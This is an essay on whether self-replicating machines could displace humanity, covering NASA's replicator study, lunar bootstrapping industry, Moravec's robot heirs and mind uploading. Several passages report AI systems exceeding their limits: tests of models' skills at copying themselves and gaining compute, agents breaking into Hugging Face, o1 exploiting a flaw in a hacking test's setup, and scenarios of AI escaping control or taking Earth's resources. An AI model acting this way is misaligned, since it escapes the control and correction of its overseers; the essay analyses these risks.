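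1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, gives the copy its program and switches it on. The copy must then do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and makes the parts itself.
4. It starts from ore and soil.

The team expected each of the last two stages to be much harder than the ones before. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal summary of the study, looked at what would make such missions feasible by the end of the twentieth century. Nobody has built the factory. Later designs have been more modest. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), for example, starts with machines that cannot fully copy themselves and works towards closure over about 20 years.

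### Intelligence came before capable bodies

By one measure, the millionfold gain in computing power that Joy expected by 2030 arrived eight years early. A fast personal computer in 2000 did very roughly a billion calculations a second, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, does about a million billion. The comparison favors the H100, which reaches that speed only on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI and costs as much as a car, but Joy's forecast about hardware was still good.

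Software has improved quickly too. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That was OpenAI's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. When Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions in July 2026, the agents did all the engineering, but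 the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Joy's date of 2030 looks reasonable for work done on a computer, but machines are much further behind at physical work. They could write essays and prove theorems before any of them could reliably clear a kitchen table. Moravec had expected the opposite order, with household robots first and abstract reasoning last.

The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Factories were already using more than four million industrial robots, most of them arms that repeat a fixed set of movements. Many of the humanoids went to laboratories, shows and training centres rather than to jobs. The Chinese maker UBTech told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that its factory humanoid was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

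Robot makers publish few figures on reliability. One of the better accounts comes from Figure, a Californian company whose robots loaded metal sheets at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about eleven months. In November 2025 it reported that they had loaded over 90,000 parts and run for more than 1,250 hours. A person with a full-time job works that many hours in about eight months. Figure said the forearm was the component that failed most often. The company aimed to place more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly, but building a robot takes many steps, and even rare errors add up. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. A robot species would have to find and correct its mistakes without the human help available in a car plant.

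Energy is a smaller problem. Humanoids typically run for only a few hours on a charge, but UBTech's newest model can change its own battery. Within a year or two, a solar panel generates as much energy as it took to make, and it lasts for decades, so a machine economy could power its own growth if it could manufacture the panels.

### Machines that already build machines

Robots have been making robots for a long time. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open a plant in November 1980 where robots would make other robots, with about 100 human supervisors. Within five years, the plant was to produce $300 million worth of goods a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary factory would need for the same output. Since 2001, Fanuc has run some production with the lights off, reportedly without supervision for up to 30 days at a time.

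The automation is impressive, but the plant lacks most of the closure it would need to reproduce itself. Other companies supply its metal, chips and electricity, and technicians return when something breaks. This fits Butler's description of machines reproducing collectively with human help, as some plants reproduce with the help of bees. Freitas and Zachary similarly noted that a factory with people living in it can replicate. By that standard, the world economy is already a self-reproducing system. Joy fears that people could become an unnecessary part of it.

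Laboratory robots have made more progress with growth and repair. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots made at Columbia University from identical bars that have magnets at the ends and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined into one flat shape. It crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In other experiments, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it had found, and one tetrahedron helped loose bars form another.

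This is progress on repair, since most robots cannot replace any part of themselves. But an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, and the team had built the ledge and an obstacle where they would help the robot fold. Each bar also had its own motors, battery and controller, so the experiment is rather like the missing fuse example. The robots have not passed the first of NASA's four stages.

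Xenobots come closer to reproduction in the biological sense. They are clumps of frog cells, each less than a millimetre across, that swim by beating tiny hairs. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that groups of xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles. Some piles grew into new xenobots that could swim and make piles of their own. Ball-shaped xenobots usually produced only one or two generations. A computer program then searched for better shapes and found a C-shaped one that produced up to four.

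The xenobots also depended on a supply of ready-made parts, because the researchers had to provide fresh living cells for each generation. The offspring grew into balls even when their parents were C-shaped, so the improvement was not inherited. In von Neumann's terms, xenobots have a constructor but no copier, so no description of the shape passed from parent to offspring.

### What became of gray goo

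Joy also feared gray goo, the tiny replicators that Drexler had warned might destroy the biosphere. Joy thought the breakthrough that would lead to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but more than 26 years later nobody has built a general-purpose one. In 2000 Robert Freitas, who had worked on the NASA study, calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* that heat would make a sudden disaster much harder. Turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules of heat per kilogram, on his assumptions. Replicators that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by no more than about 4 degrees would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would produce enough heat to be detected. People would have time to respond only if somebody was watching and had a way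 to stop the replicators. By 2004 Drexler himself thought the accident unlikely. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, because small machines fixed inside a factory could do the same work. They considered deliberate misuse a greater danger. Their argument removes most of the reason to expect a laboratory accident to start gray goo, but it does not remove Joy's worry about weapons.

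### Copying software is easier than making chips

An AI system can also reproduce by copying its files to another computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of the skills this would require, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new computer and stay there.

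The AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to copy themselves in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed. The tests were simplified and covered each skill separately, so a high score would not prove that a model could complete the whole process. But these results are more than a year old, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can now get into real computers they were not meant to reach.

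Copying software is quick. If a large model takes up a terabyte, sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. But each copy needs a powerful computer to run on. A rogue program could spread rapidly through existing machines, but after that its numbers could grow only as fast as industry built new ones. It would be more like a very capable computer virus than a robot species. It could do enormous harm, but it would still need people to keep the electricity on and replace broken hardware.

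Chips are probably the hardest part for machines to make without people. A factory makes advanced chips by putting a wafer of extremely pure silicon through hundreds of steps over several months, building up patterns a few thousandths of the width of a hair or smaller. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and the other parts from thousands of other companies. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A new factory can cost 20 billion dollars and take several years to build. ASML's latest machine weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed.

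A robot species might avoid some of these difficulties by using simpler chips. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that a self-replicating system could use components of very limited complexity, but machine intelligence currently depends on the most complex ones. Matching one H100 would take about a million processors from the year 2000, and at 30 watts each they would use 30 megawatts, nearly eighteen times the power of the lunar seed. Better programs might need far less computing, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. With present methods, though, machines intelligent enough to run a robot economy need the parts that would be hardest for that economy to make.

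The step Joy called "small" therefore looks like the one that would take longest. Intelligent machines could shorten it by designing simpler tools and better robots, and they could use existing industry as a working example. They would still need years to build mines, refineries and chip factories, and they would need human labour until they could build and run these themselves. One sign of progress would be a company that could build, equip and run a chip factory with almost no people anywhere in its supply chain. No company is close to that in 2026.

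People could use this dependence to stop a hostile robot population if the makers of chips and spare parts agreed to withhold them. The dependence offers much less protection against being priced out or gradually losing control. ASML's engineers, for example, would have little reason to stop building lithography machines for paying customers, even if AI made all of those customers' decisions.

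## Could robot industry move into space and leave Earth to people?

Moving robot industry into space might end its competition with people for land and energy without anyone having to stop building robots. Firms whose robots worked on the Moon, for example, would not need to outbid farmers for land. Machines can work without air, water or soil, and in space they can collect sunlight without clouds blocking it, whereas people can live unaided only on Earth.

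In 2013 Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and three colleagues modelled how robot industry might begin moving into space. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, they describe an industry that starts with a few tonnes of equipment on the Moon and ends by making everything it needs. They were worried that Earth would run short of energy and minerals, and they never mention Joy. But an industry like theirs would also give machines somewhere other than Earth to live.

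### Six generations on the Moon

NASA's 1980 study described landing a complete 100-tonne factory on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues proposed landing far less and letting the industry grow over about 20 years. The first machines would be modern ones from Earth. They would use lunar soil to make a second set, which would be heavy and inefficient because it was made of poor "mongrel alloys". That set would then make a better one. The team compared this to starting again with the machines of the 1700s and working back up to the present. They expected it to take decades rather than centuries, because engineers already know how the later machines work and Earth would at first supply the parts that are hardest to make.

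The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Every hour it takes in 20 kilograms of soil and makes 4 kilograms of parts. If it ran 70 per cent of the time for two years, it would make about 49 tonnes of parts, more than six times its own weight. That is enough for only two or three new sets, because crude machines weigh two and a half times as much as modern ones that do the same job. The number of sets would still grow exponentially, doubling or tripling every two years.

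| Generation | What it adds | Electronics | How people control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | Operators steer the robots |
| 2 | More output, then plastics and rubber | Earth sends complete boxes | Operators on Earth |
| 3 | Larger chemical plants, simple fabrics | 90% made on the Moon, chips from Earth | Operators, with trials of autonomy |
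| 4 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95% made on the Moon | Close supervision |
| 5 | Chip and robot factories, ships for the asteroid belt | 99% made on the Moon | Loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything else it needs | 100% made on the Moon | Very little |

The fifth generation also stockpiles material for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of equipment and robots to the asteroid belt. The team wanted to move the industry off the Moon quickly because lunar ice, the source of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, would run out.

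They avoided calling any of this a self-replicator because no single site would make a complete copy of itself. One laboratory could make chips for the entire Moon and ship them to the machines building robots elsewhere. Butler had described machines reproducing collectively in a similar way.

In the faster of the team's two main cases, people land 41 tonnes in total and finish with up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slower case, where the factories work at half their full rate, people land only 12 tonnes and finish with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. The large-scale benefits then arrive about eight years later. After that, the industry needs nothing more from Earth. The team estimates that within a few more decades it could have millions of times the industrial capacity of the United States.

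### What the growth depends on

These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Metzger and colleagues assumed that each printer would produce half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speed, a generation might need ten years to build the next, while machines broke down and operators on Earth had to be paid. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the extra printers must also be printed. A 300-kilogram printer that produced 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70 per cent of the time would take nearly six months to make its own weight in parts. (The paper gives about three months, apparently by mistake.) The team suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which they thought could reach a kilogram an hour.

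Sunlight matters almost as much. Solar panels might run the industry 70 per cent of the time on high ground near the lunar poles, but only 40 per cent of the time nearer the equator. That difference cut the industry's growth by more than a factor of ten, because each generation produces only 57 per cent as much as it would near the pole. Over five generations, these losses compound to leave about 6 per cent of the polar output.

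Launch costs depend partly on the robots' skill. In the main case, a robot needs four to eight weeks to assemble an average machine. If robots take three times as long, people must either wait another six to eight years or land 83 tonnes instead of 41, because the early robots all come from Earth. UBTech's factory humanoids were still much less productive than people in 2026, so the slower case is worth taking seriously.

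The plan would also cost more than the tonnages suggest. For 12 tonnes of cargo bound for the Moon, the launch to low Earth orbit alone would have cost about half a billion dollars at the prices of the time. The team did not estimate the cost of getting from there to the Moon's surface, developing the technology or paying the people who would operate the robots by remote control.

Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, later made a rough estimate that the equipment would cost between 17 and 60 billion dollars if its cost per tonne matched that of the International Space Station. He thought it would be much cheaper, but he also wanted a crewed lunar base, because robots could not yet diagnose and repair one another. Without people there, he wrote, the earlier model "may prove far too simplistic". He put the whole programme at 9 billion dollars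 a year for 40 years, or 360 billion, about 700 times the launch cost. He still considered it affordable, since the countries behind the space station could pay for it with less than 30 per cent of their civil space budgets.

As of 2026, the first of the six generations has not begun, and nobody is known to have made a usable product on the Moon from lunar soil. The progress has been in laboratories on Earth. In 2023 NASA engineers extracted oxygen from simulated lunar soil in a vacuum chamber, using a laser in place of concentrated sunlight. The same year, Jeff Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, announced that it had made solar cells from simulated soil. In March 2025 a NASA drill landed near the Moon's south pole to look for ice, but its lander tipped over and the drill could not reach the ground. Launches have become much cheaper, and some metal printers on Earth now lay down several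 kilograms an hour, but they use refined wire that no lunar machine can make.

### A food chain made of machines

Metzger and colleagues call the mature industry a "robotosphere". People on Earth eat at the top of a natural food chain in which grass grows from sunlight, air and soil, and cattle turn the grass into beef. Space has no such chain, so astronauts must bring or make everything they use. Robots could fill that gap by turning rock, ice and sunlight into fuel, metal and finished goods. Because metals are plentiful in the asteroid belt and ices further out, robots in different regions would have to exchange materials over huge distances. The team imagined "robo-ecologists" who would study this system and keep it serving human purposes, and artists who would make sure it was beautiful.

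Metzger later conceded that a self-expanding robot industry would be easier to start on Earth, but he thought even a tenfold increase in industry on the Earth's surface would do great harm to living things. He wrote that space offers "real estate that biology does not need". He expected electricity generation and computing to move first, since microwaves can carry both power and data to the ground. Manufacturing on Earth could eventually go underground.

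Moving robot industry into space is a good answer to rising rents, provided that firms go. A firm that can outbid a farmer for land will keep doing so until it can earn more in orbit. Since Earth is the easier place to start, firms left to themselves would probably fill much of it first. Governments could get them to move sooner by taxing land heavily or reserving it for food, but they would need to do so before industry in space was ready.

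The comparison with a food chain also leaves out who is in charge. Cattle feed people, without ever having agreed to, because people can fence them in and decide which ones breed. Metzger and colleagues assume that people will have the same control over the robotosphere, even after it has spread across the solar system, but do not explain how people would keep that control.

### Moravec's robots without masters

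Moravec had imagined a similar ecology twenty years earlier, but he gave people a much less secure place in it. In his version, biological humans keep Earth and live on taxes from robot companies. High taxes on large or dangerous plants push those companies to do their boldest work in space. A small "seed" placed on an asteroid uses the material around it to grow into a research station, which sends new designs back to Earth. People who want to become something far beyond human must also leave, giving up their pensions, votes and right to live on Earth in return for enough money to set up in space.

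Moravec expected some of the companies on Earth to fail eventually, leaving their space divisions on their own. He called these divisions, along with the former humans, "Exes". The divisions would start out with human law built into their software, but they would redesign themselves with no voters to direct them, and he expected the laws to lose their force. He thought most Exes would still stay decent, because very long-lived beings have much to gain from a good reputation.

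That gives Exes a reason to treat one another well, since each may someday need the others. It gives them less reason to treat people well if people have nothing to offer. Moravec expected that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning another would take its matter and energy for its own use. He wrote that this might be routine for humans who stayed too long on slow Earth before joining the Exes.

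He proposed to protect Earth with a planetary defence run by robot companies whose built-in laws would oblige them to suppress outlaws. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", which would leave the defenders further behind every year. If the two economies started equal, and the space economy tripled every year while Earth's grew by 10 per cent, the space economy would be about 23,000 times larger after ten years. The defence could work only if those who controlled a good part of the space economy were willing to protect Earth.

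### How long would the room last?

Moravec thought a superintelligence in space could grow for a very long time before it left "the barest mark on the galaxy". He may be right about the galaxy, but at the speed Metzger and colleagues describe, robot industry would fill the solar system within a human lifetime.

Their fifth generation uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year, and they suppose that energy use then triples annually. After 11 years it would exceed the 10²⁰ joules a year that the United States uses. They stop following the trend roughly two decades later, at a billion times American energy use. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, or 120 trillion times American use. If the tripling continued, energy use would grow from the American level to the Sun's full output in about 30 years (3³⁰ is 206 trillion), rising from a third of that output to all of it in the last year.

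| Growth per year | Time to grow a billionfold | Time from US energy use to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 19 years | 30 years |
| Doubling | 30 years | 47 years |
| 10% | 217 years | 340 years |
| 3% | 701 years | 1,100 years |

The top row extends a simple model far beyond anything its makers tested, so it should not be taken as a forecast. An industry that size would also have to dismantle planets to get enough material for its solar collectors. But slower growth would only delay reaching the limit. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the world economy in recent decades, industry would still reach it in less time than has passed since ancient Greece.

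Expanding to other stars would not prevent competition for resources for long, because travel is slow. Suppose machines spread from the Sun at a constant speed and settle every star they reach. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time since they set out, so after a century it is growing by about 3 per cent a year, and after a thousand years by only 0.3 per cent. Any population that grew faster than that would end up competing for the resources it already had. Bernal foresaw the same problem for his space colonies in 1929.

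If people remained in charge of the robot industry, they could decide to stop its expansion. In a discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about dismantling the Sun for its material, one reader argued that any government with a little respect for human rights would probably leave the Sun alone, because most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. If that is right, industry would fill the solar system only if people lost control of it, or if whoever controlled it wanted growth above everything else.

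### Would machines spare Earth's sunlight?

Even then, Earth might seem too small to be worth taking. It intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If the industry's energy use tripled every year, that extra light would cover about a hundredth of a second of growth.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Earth would not be safe just because it receives a tiny share of the Sun's light. He compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. That is the same fraction of his wealth, but he would not hand it over merely because he could afford to. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain slightly more energy by leaving no gap for Earth, and if it cared nothing for people, it would have no reason to give up that energy.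 Earth would then receive the collectors' waste heat but no light for its plants.

The argument assumes that at least one machine will try to get all the energy it can. Yudkowsky expects this because companies would regard an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody as a failure, and would build another. He also points to OpenAI's o1 model, which found during a 2024 hacking test that its target had failed to start. It found a second flaw in the test equipment, started the target itself and made it return the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that a persistent machine would keep growing after it finished its task. The parcel robot with one van, for example, would not need the energy of a star.

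Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a more immediate reason for an indifferent machine to destroy living things: it could burn them as fuel. He recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. That ratio is about right for a forest but too high for the planet as a whole. But this energy would be worth having only to machines still confined to Earth. All the living matter on the planet holds very roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

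Yudkowsky doubts that people could trade their work for sunlight. He points out that Arnault would buy a biscuit for 77 dollars only if he wanted one and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. People have a comparative advantage in something, but their work may still be worth less to a machine than the sunlight that keeps them alive. This seems correct for ordinary labour. People might have something rarer to offer, such as knowledge of what it is like to be human, but that would help only if the machines were curious about it.

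A more promising reply is that machines might care about people slightly. Humans spend far more than a millionth of their income on protecting animals that can do nothing for them in return. AI systems might acquire some of that concern, because they learn from human writing and developers reward them for seeming considerate. In that case, the size of the solar system does matter. If a machine had only the sunlight falling on Earth and devoted a billionth of it to people, they would get about 174 megawatts, the output of a modest power station, which would be nearly useless to them. A billionth of the Sun's total output is more than twice all the sunlight that Earth receives.

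That is the best argument for abundance, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that machines with a slight concern for people may not care about what people want. Humans, for example, are fond of dogs but have bred some that can hardly breathe. The second is timing. Earth is a tiny share of the resources available to machines that already control the Sun's energy, but it's nearly all they have at the start, when the mines, chip factories and power stations are still here. A machine that would spare Earth later might do terrible damage while it was getting started, or in a fight with people trying to stop it.

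If machines cared a great deal about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Yudkowsky observes that 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes many times more energy, but there would still be plenty of sunlight.

Enforceable agreements might protect people even from machines that did not care about them at all. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to bring even unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future. His reasons are mainly moral, since he expects such AIs to be conscious and to share many human concepts. There is also a practical case, because machines with different goals would need secure property among themselves, and each might hesitate to rob the weakest owner for fear of being robbed next. But the strong have often respected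 one another's property while taking everyone else's. European settlers in America, for example, recognised each other's titles to land they had seized from the people living there.

An agreement is easier to enforce while one side still needs the other. During the first generations of machines on the Moon, people could halt the industry by refusing to send electronics, which make up about 5 per cent of the mass of the first set. Metzger and colleagues plan to end that dependence as soon as possible, because otherwise more parts must be launched as the industry grows. An industry of 40,000 tonnes would contain around 2,000 tonnes of electronics. People could choose to keep supplying the chips anyway, accepting slower growth so that they could still halt the industry, but whoever gave up that control first would see their industry grow faster than everyone else's.

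### Could simpler machines do the work?

Metzger thought the industry would be safe for a different reason. He wrote in 2016 that it would need only the sort of automation that factories were already installing, not general artificial intelligence, and so it would not be "a threat by itself".

The 2013 paper by Metzger and colleagues is less reassuring. They use Moravec's scale of animal intelligence, which rises from mouse-like to monkey-like to human-like robots. They write that the lunar stage needs only mouse-like robots, although their table describes the sixth generation as monkey-like. They expect human-like robots for the spread across the solar system and add that managing such a large industry will require further advances in AI.

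Both statements can be true if the later one refers only to the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so people on Earth can supervise a robot and correct its mistakes. The round trip takes roughly half an hour to an hour for the asteroid Ceres and most of a working day for Pluto, so machines that far away have to deal with surprises on their own. But nearly all of the growth, and the great benefits Metzger promises, such as making Mars habitable, come from the later stages, beyond the Moon. The industry therefore needs its most capable machines where people are least able to supervise them.

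Simple machines could be dangerous too. Replicators without minds could in principle overrun a planet, which is why gray goo frightened people. AI systems in 2026 reason much better than they handle objects, so a company that set up a lunar factory now would probably put a general AI system in charge of clumsy robots, even if the job didn't require one.

Metzger accepted that AI might destroy humanity and proposed doing the riskiest research at a safe distance from Earth, though he called this only a partial solution. Distance helps contain things that have to travel physically, such as an engineered microbe, and Moravec suggested isolating dangerous organisms in space for that reason. Software, however, can leave by radio. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents reached Hugging Face over a network, and a laboratory on the Moon would also need a link to Earth for its results to be useful.

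Engineers could make the link very slow. A one-terabyte model would need about three months to cross a one-megabit-per-second link, which would give people time to notice, but a short, persuasive message would get through at once. The laboratory's location is another drawback, because Metzger wanted the new space industry to build its computers. An AI that escaped control there would be next to the one industry designed to run without people.

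### Would people take their conflicts with them?

Metzger and colleagues also saw a danger from people. Resources and labour limit a nation's industry on Earth, but robots in space could build more robots until they reached the limits of the solar system. The first nation to control such an industry would therefore have a "perpetual lead" over any that followed. If output triples every year, a two-year head start makes the leader nine times as large as its rival for as long as both keep growing, so the leader has 90 per cent of the total when the two industries meet.

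A warning like that also gives each government a reason to try to get there first, and the quickest way to do that is to give the machines more freedom and fewer safeguards. In 2016 Metzger proposed that a coalition of nations lead the project, which would avoid a race if the members trusted one another. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it does not settle who owns what a robot digs up there.

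In his essay, Joy considered escape into space for people rather than factories. He reported that some serious people already wanted to colonise the galaxy with self-copying probes. He thought that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the timetable, humanity might have to leave Earth by the middle of this century to survive. He asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, who would be nearly everyone. He also thought that those who left would probably take their problems with them, or find that the problems reached them later.

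Moving the robot industry into space while people stay on Earth answers his question about those left behind, because nobody has to leave, but it does not address his other point. Robots that compete for land on Earth because their owners reward growth would keep competing in the asteroid belt for the same reason, and could return once they had outgrown it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space on a large scale would make human extinction more likely. Colonies would be hard to govern from Earth and might become armed rivals. A ban on a dangerous technology is already difficult to enforce on one planet, and would be far harder to enforce if another world could develop the technology out of sight. Metzger counts asteroid defence among the great benefits of space industry, but the ability to steer asteroids away from Earth could also be used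 to steer them towards it. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across, hitting Earth at 20 kilometres a second, would release more than twice as much energy as the United States uses in a year.

Deudney was writing mainly about human settlements, and some of his argument would not apply to robot outposts that people controlled, because these would have no ambitions of their own. His argument applies more strongly to Moravec's Exes, which nobody controls and which change into new kinds of being as they spread. But a large enough space industry could also protect Earth from natural disasters that nobody can prevent today, and send relief after a volcanic eruption that blocked out the Sun. Large asteroids hit Earth so rarely, however, that even a small yearly chance of somebody aiming one would outweigh the natural danger.

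Deudney would keep satellites, science and asteroid surveys, but give up colonisation unless people can first learn to govern it. Giving it up would require the leading powers to agree on limits and check that everyone kept them. If they could do that, they could probably also run a lunar industry together, using chips still made on Earth.

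## If people became machines, or machines were our heirs, would humanity have been displaced?

An industry on the Moon would keep robots away from people, whereas Ray Kurzweil proposed that people become machines themselves, which would leave nobody for the robots to displace. Hans Moravec thought that even separate machines would be humanity's children, and parents don't usually think of their heirs as displacing them.

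If merger with machines works, people alive today survive in another form. Under succession, machines replace humans in carrying on civilisation. Defenders of succession accept that humans may disappear but deny that this would be a disaster, so only merger can reassure someone who is afraid of being killed.

### How people might turn into machines

Joy described merging with machines as the second dream of robotics, after machines that do all the work. People would gradually replace themselves with technology and become nearly immortal by "downloading" their minds, which most writers now call uploading. He saw the first hints of this in a then-recent *Wired* cover about implanting computer devices in the human body. In 1998, the man on the cover, the British engineer Kevin Warwick, had a chip implanted in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights.

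Kurzweil expects people to add machinery to themselves rather than leave their bodies. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect the brain to external computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would keep growing until it did most of the thinking, so people would not have to choose a single moment to stop being human.

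Joy's friend Danny Hillis told him that people would get used to such changes. Joy had also seen him quoted in Kurzweil's book as saying that he was fond of his body but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Hillis was probably right that people would get used to merging with machines, but this is only a little reassuring, because people who had lost something in the process might no longer be able to notice.

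In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Rodney Brooks, who then ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued that people need not fear a robot species because they would put the best machine technology into their own bodies as it appeared. They would have everything the robots had as well as their own biology, and would therefore stay ahead.

For a few years, chess supported Brooks's view. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner usually adds little. A person and a machine together do better than the machine alone only while the person can do something the machine can't.

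In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) thought it would probably be possible to replace every part of someone's body and brain while preserving the person. He saw pacemakers and hearing aids as faint hints of what was coming. He had described the operation six years earlier in *Mind Children*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon gives the program a new body.

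### Would the patient survive the operation?

Whether humanity would have been displaced depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. According to the psychological theory of identity, a person survives as whoever inherits their memories, intentions and character through an unbroken chain of causes. Moravec's patient survives by this standard. Other philosophers think that each of us is a living animal, in which case the patient died on the operating table and a machine now has his memories.

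The ease of copying programs creates a problem for the psychological theory. Suppose the surgeon runs the finished program in two robots. Both remember growing up as the patient, but they cannot both be him, since they are two people who will lead separate lives, and neither has a better claim to be him. Some defenders of the theory add a rule that a person survives only if exactly one successor carries on the chain. The patient's survival would then depend on whether somebody in another room had made a second copy, which seems absurd.

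In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters. He imagined a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. The scanner normally destroys his original body, but one day it leaves him alive with a damaged heart that will kill him within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argued that this was about as good as ordinary survival, because someone with his memories and character would carry on his life.

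Most people would still want treatment for their heart. Kurzweil had a similar reaction, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that if someone secretly copied him, he would object to their disposing of the original. He was much happier with gradual replacement, although he recognised the puzzle that both procedures could end with exactly the same machine.

Many harmless steps can add up to a serious loss, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Replacing a brain's neurons gradually may therefore be less safe than it feels, since it feels safer only because no single step seems fatal. The replacement would also have to be fast. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing one a second would take more than 2,700 years. Finishing in ten years would require replacing more than 270 every second.

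Moravec was relaxed about duplicating people. People who became robots would have to leave Earth, but he thought voters might let them keep one copy here, "psychologically modified" to prefer staying, while an emboldened copy left. The person would then not have to choose between staying and leaving. But if copies can be modified this way, somebody could change what an uploaded person wants, which is a danger that ordinary survival does not involve.

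Even a successful transfer might only delay the loss. Moravec expected former humans to redesign themselves constantly while keeping a small "constitution" of basic principles, but expected natural selection to change the constitutions too. Psychological continuity comes in degrees. If each year's redesign preserves 99 per cent of a person's memories and character, about 37 per cent is left after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. Ordinary people also change as they age, but they don't have to keep up with competitors to avoid being consumed by them.

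### Would the machine feel anything?

John Searle's objection that robots couldn't be conscious matters much more for uploading than for rival robots, which could take land from people even if they felt nothing. If an uploaded mind feels nothing, the person who was uploaded has died and left behind a good imitation.

Searle thought that a computer program only manipulates symbols, whereas consciousness depends on what brains physically do. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He thought an artificial brain might be conscious even without living tissue, if it reproduced the relevant powers of a real brain as well as its pattern of signals.

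In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered what might happen as surgeons replaced a brain with silicon chips. The patient might notice no change, or might slowly go blind and try to say so, but hear their own voice calmly report a red object in front of them. Moravec's button could not rule out the second possibility, because if the program works, the patient will say that everything is fine whether or not anyone is still conscious of the red object.

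The philosopher David Chalmers found it hard to believe that a patient's experience would fade as chips replaced their neurons. Partway through the operation, the patient would have only faint experiences but would sincerely describe them as vivid. The patient would still reason normally, since the chips do everything the neurons did, yet would be completely mistaken about their own mind. Chalmers concluded that experience probably survives if the brain's organisation does.

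His argument is a good reason to think that a detailed copy of a brain could be conscious. It offers much less support for the idea that chatbots or factory robots could be, because their programs were never meant to copy a brain's organisation. It also doesn't settle whether the copy would be the same person as the original.

### Joy's doubt that the result would be human

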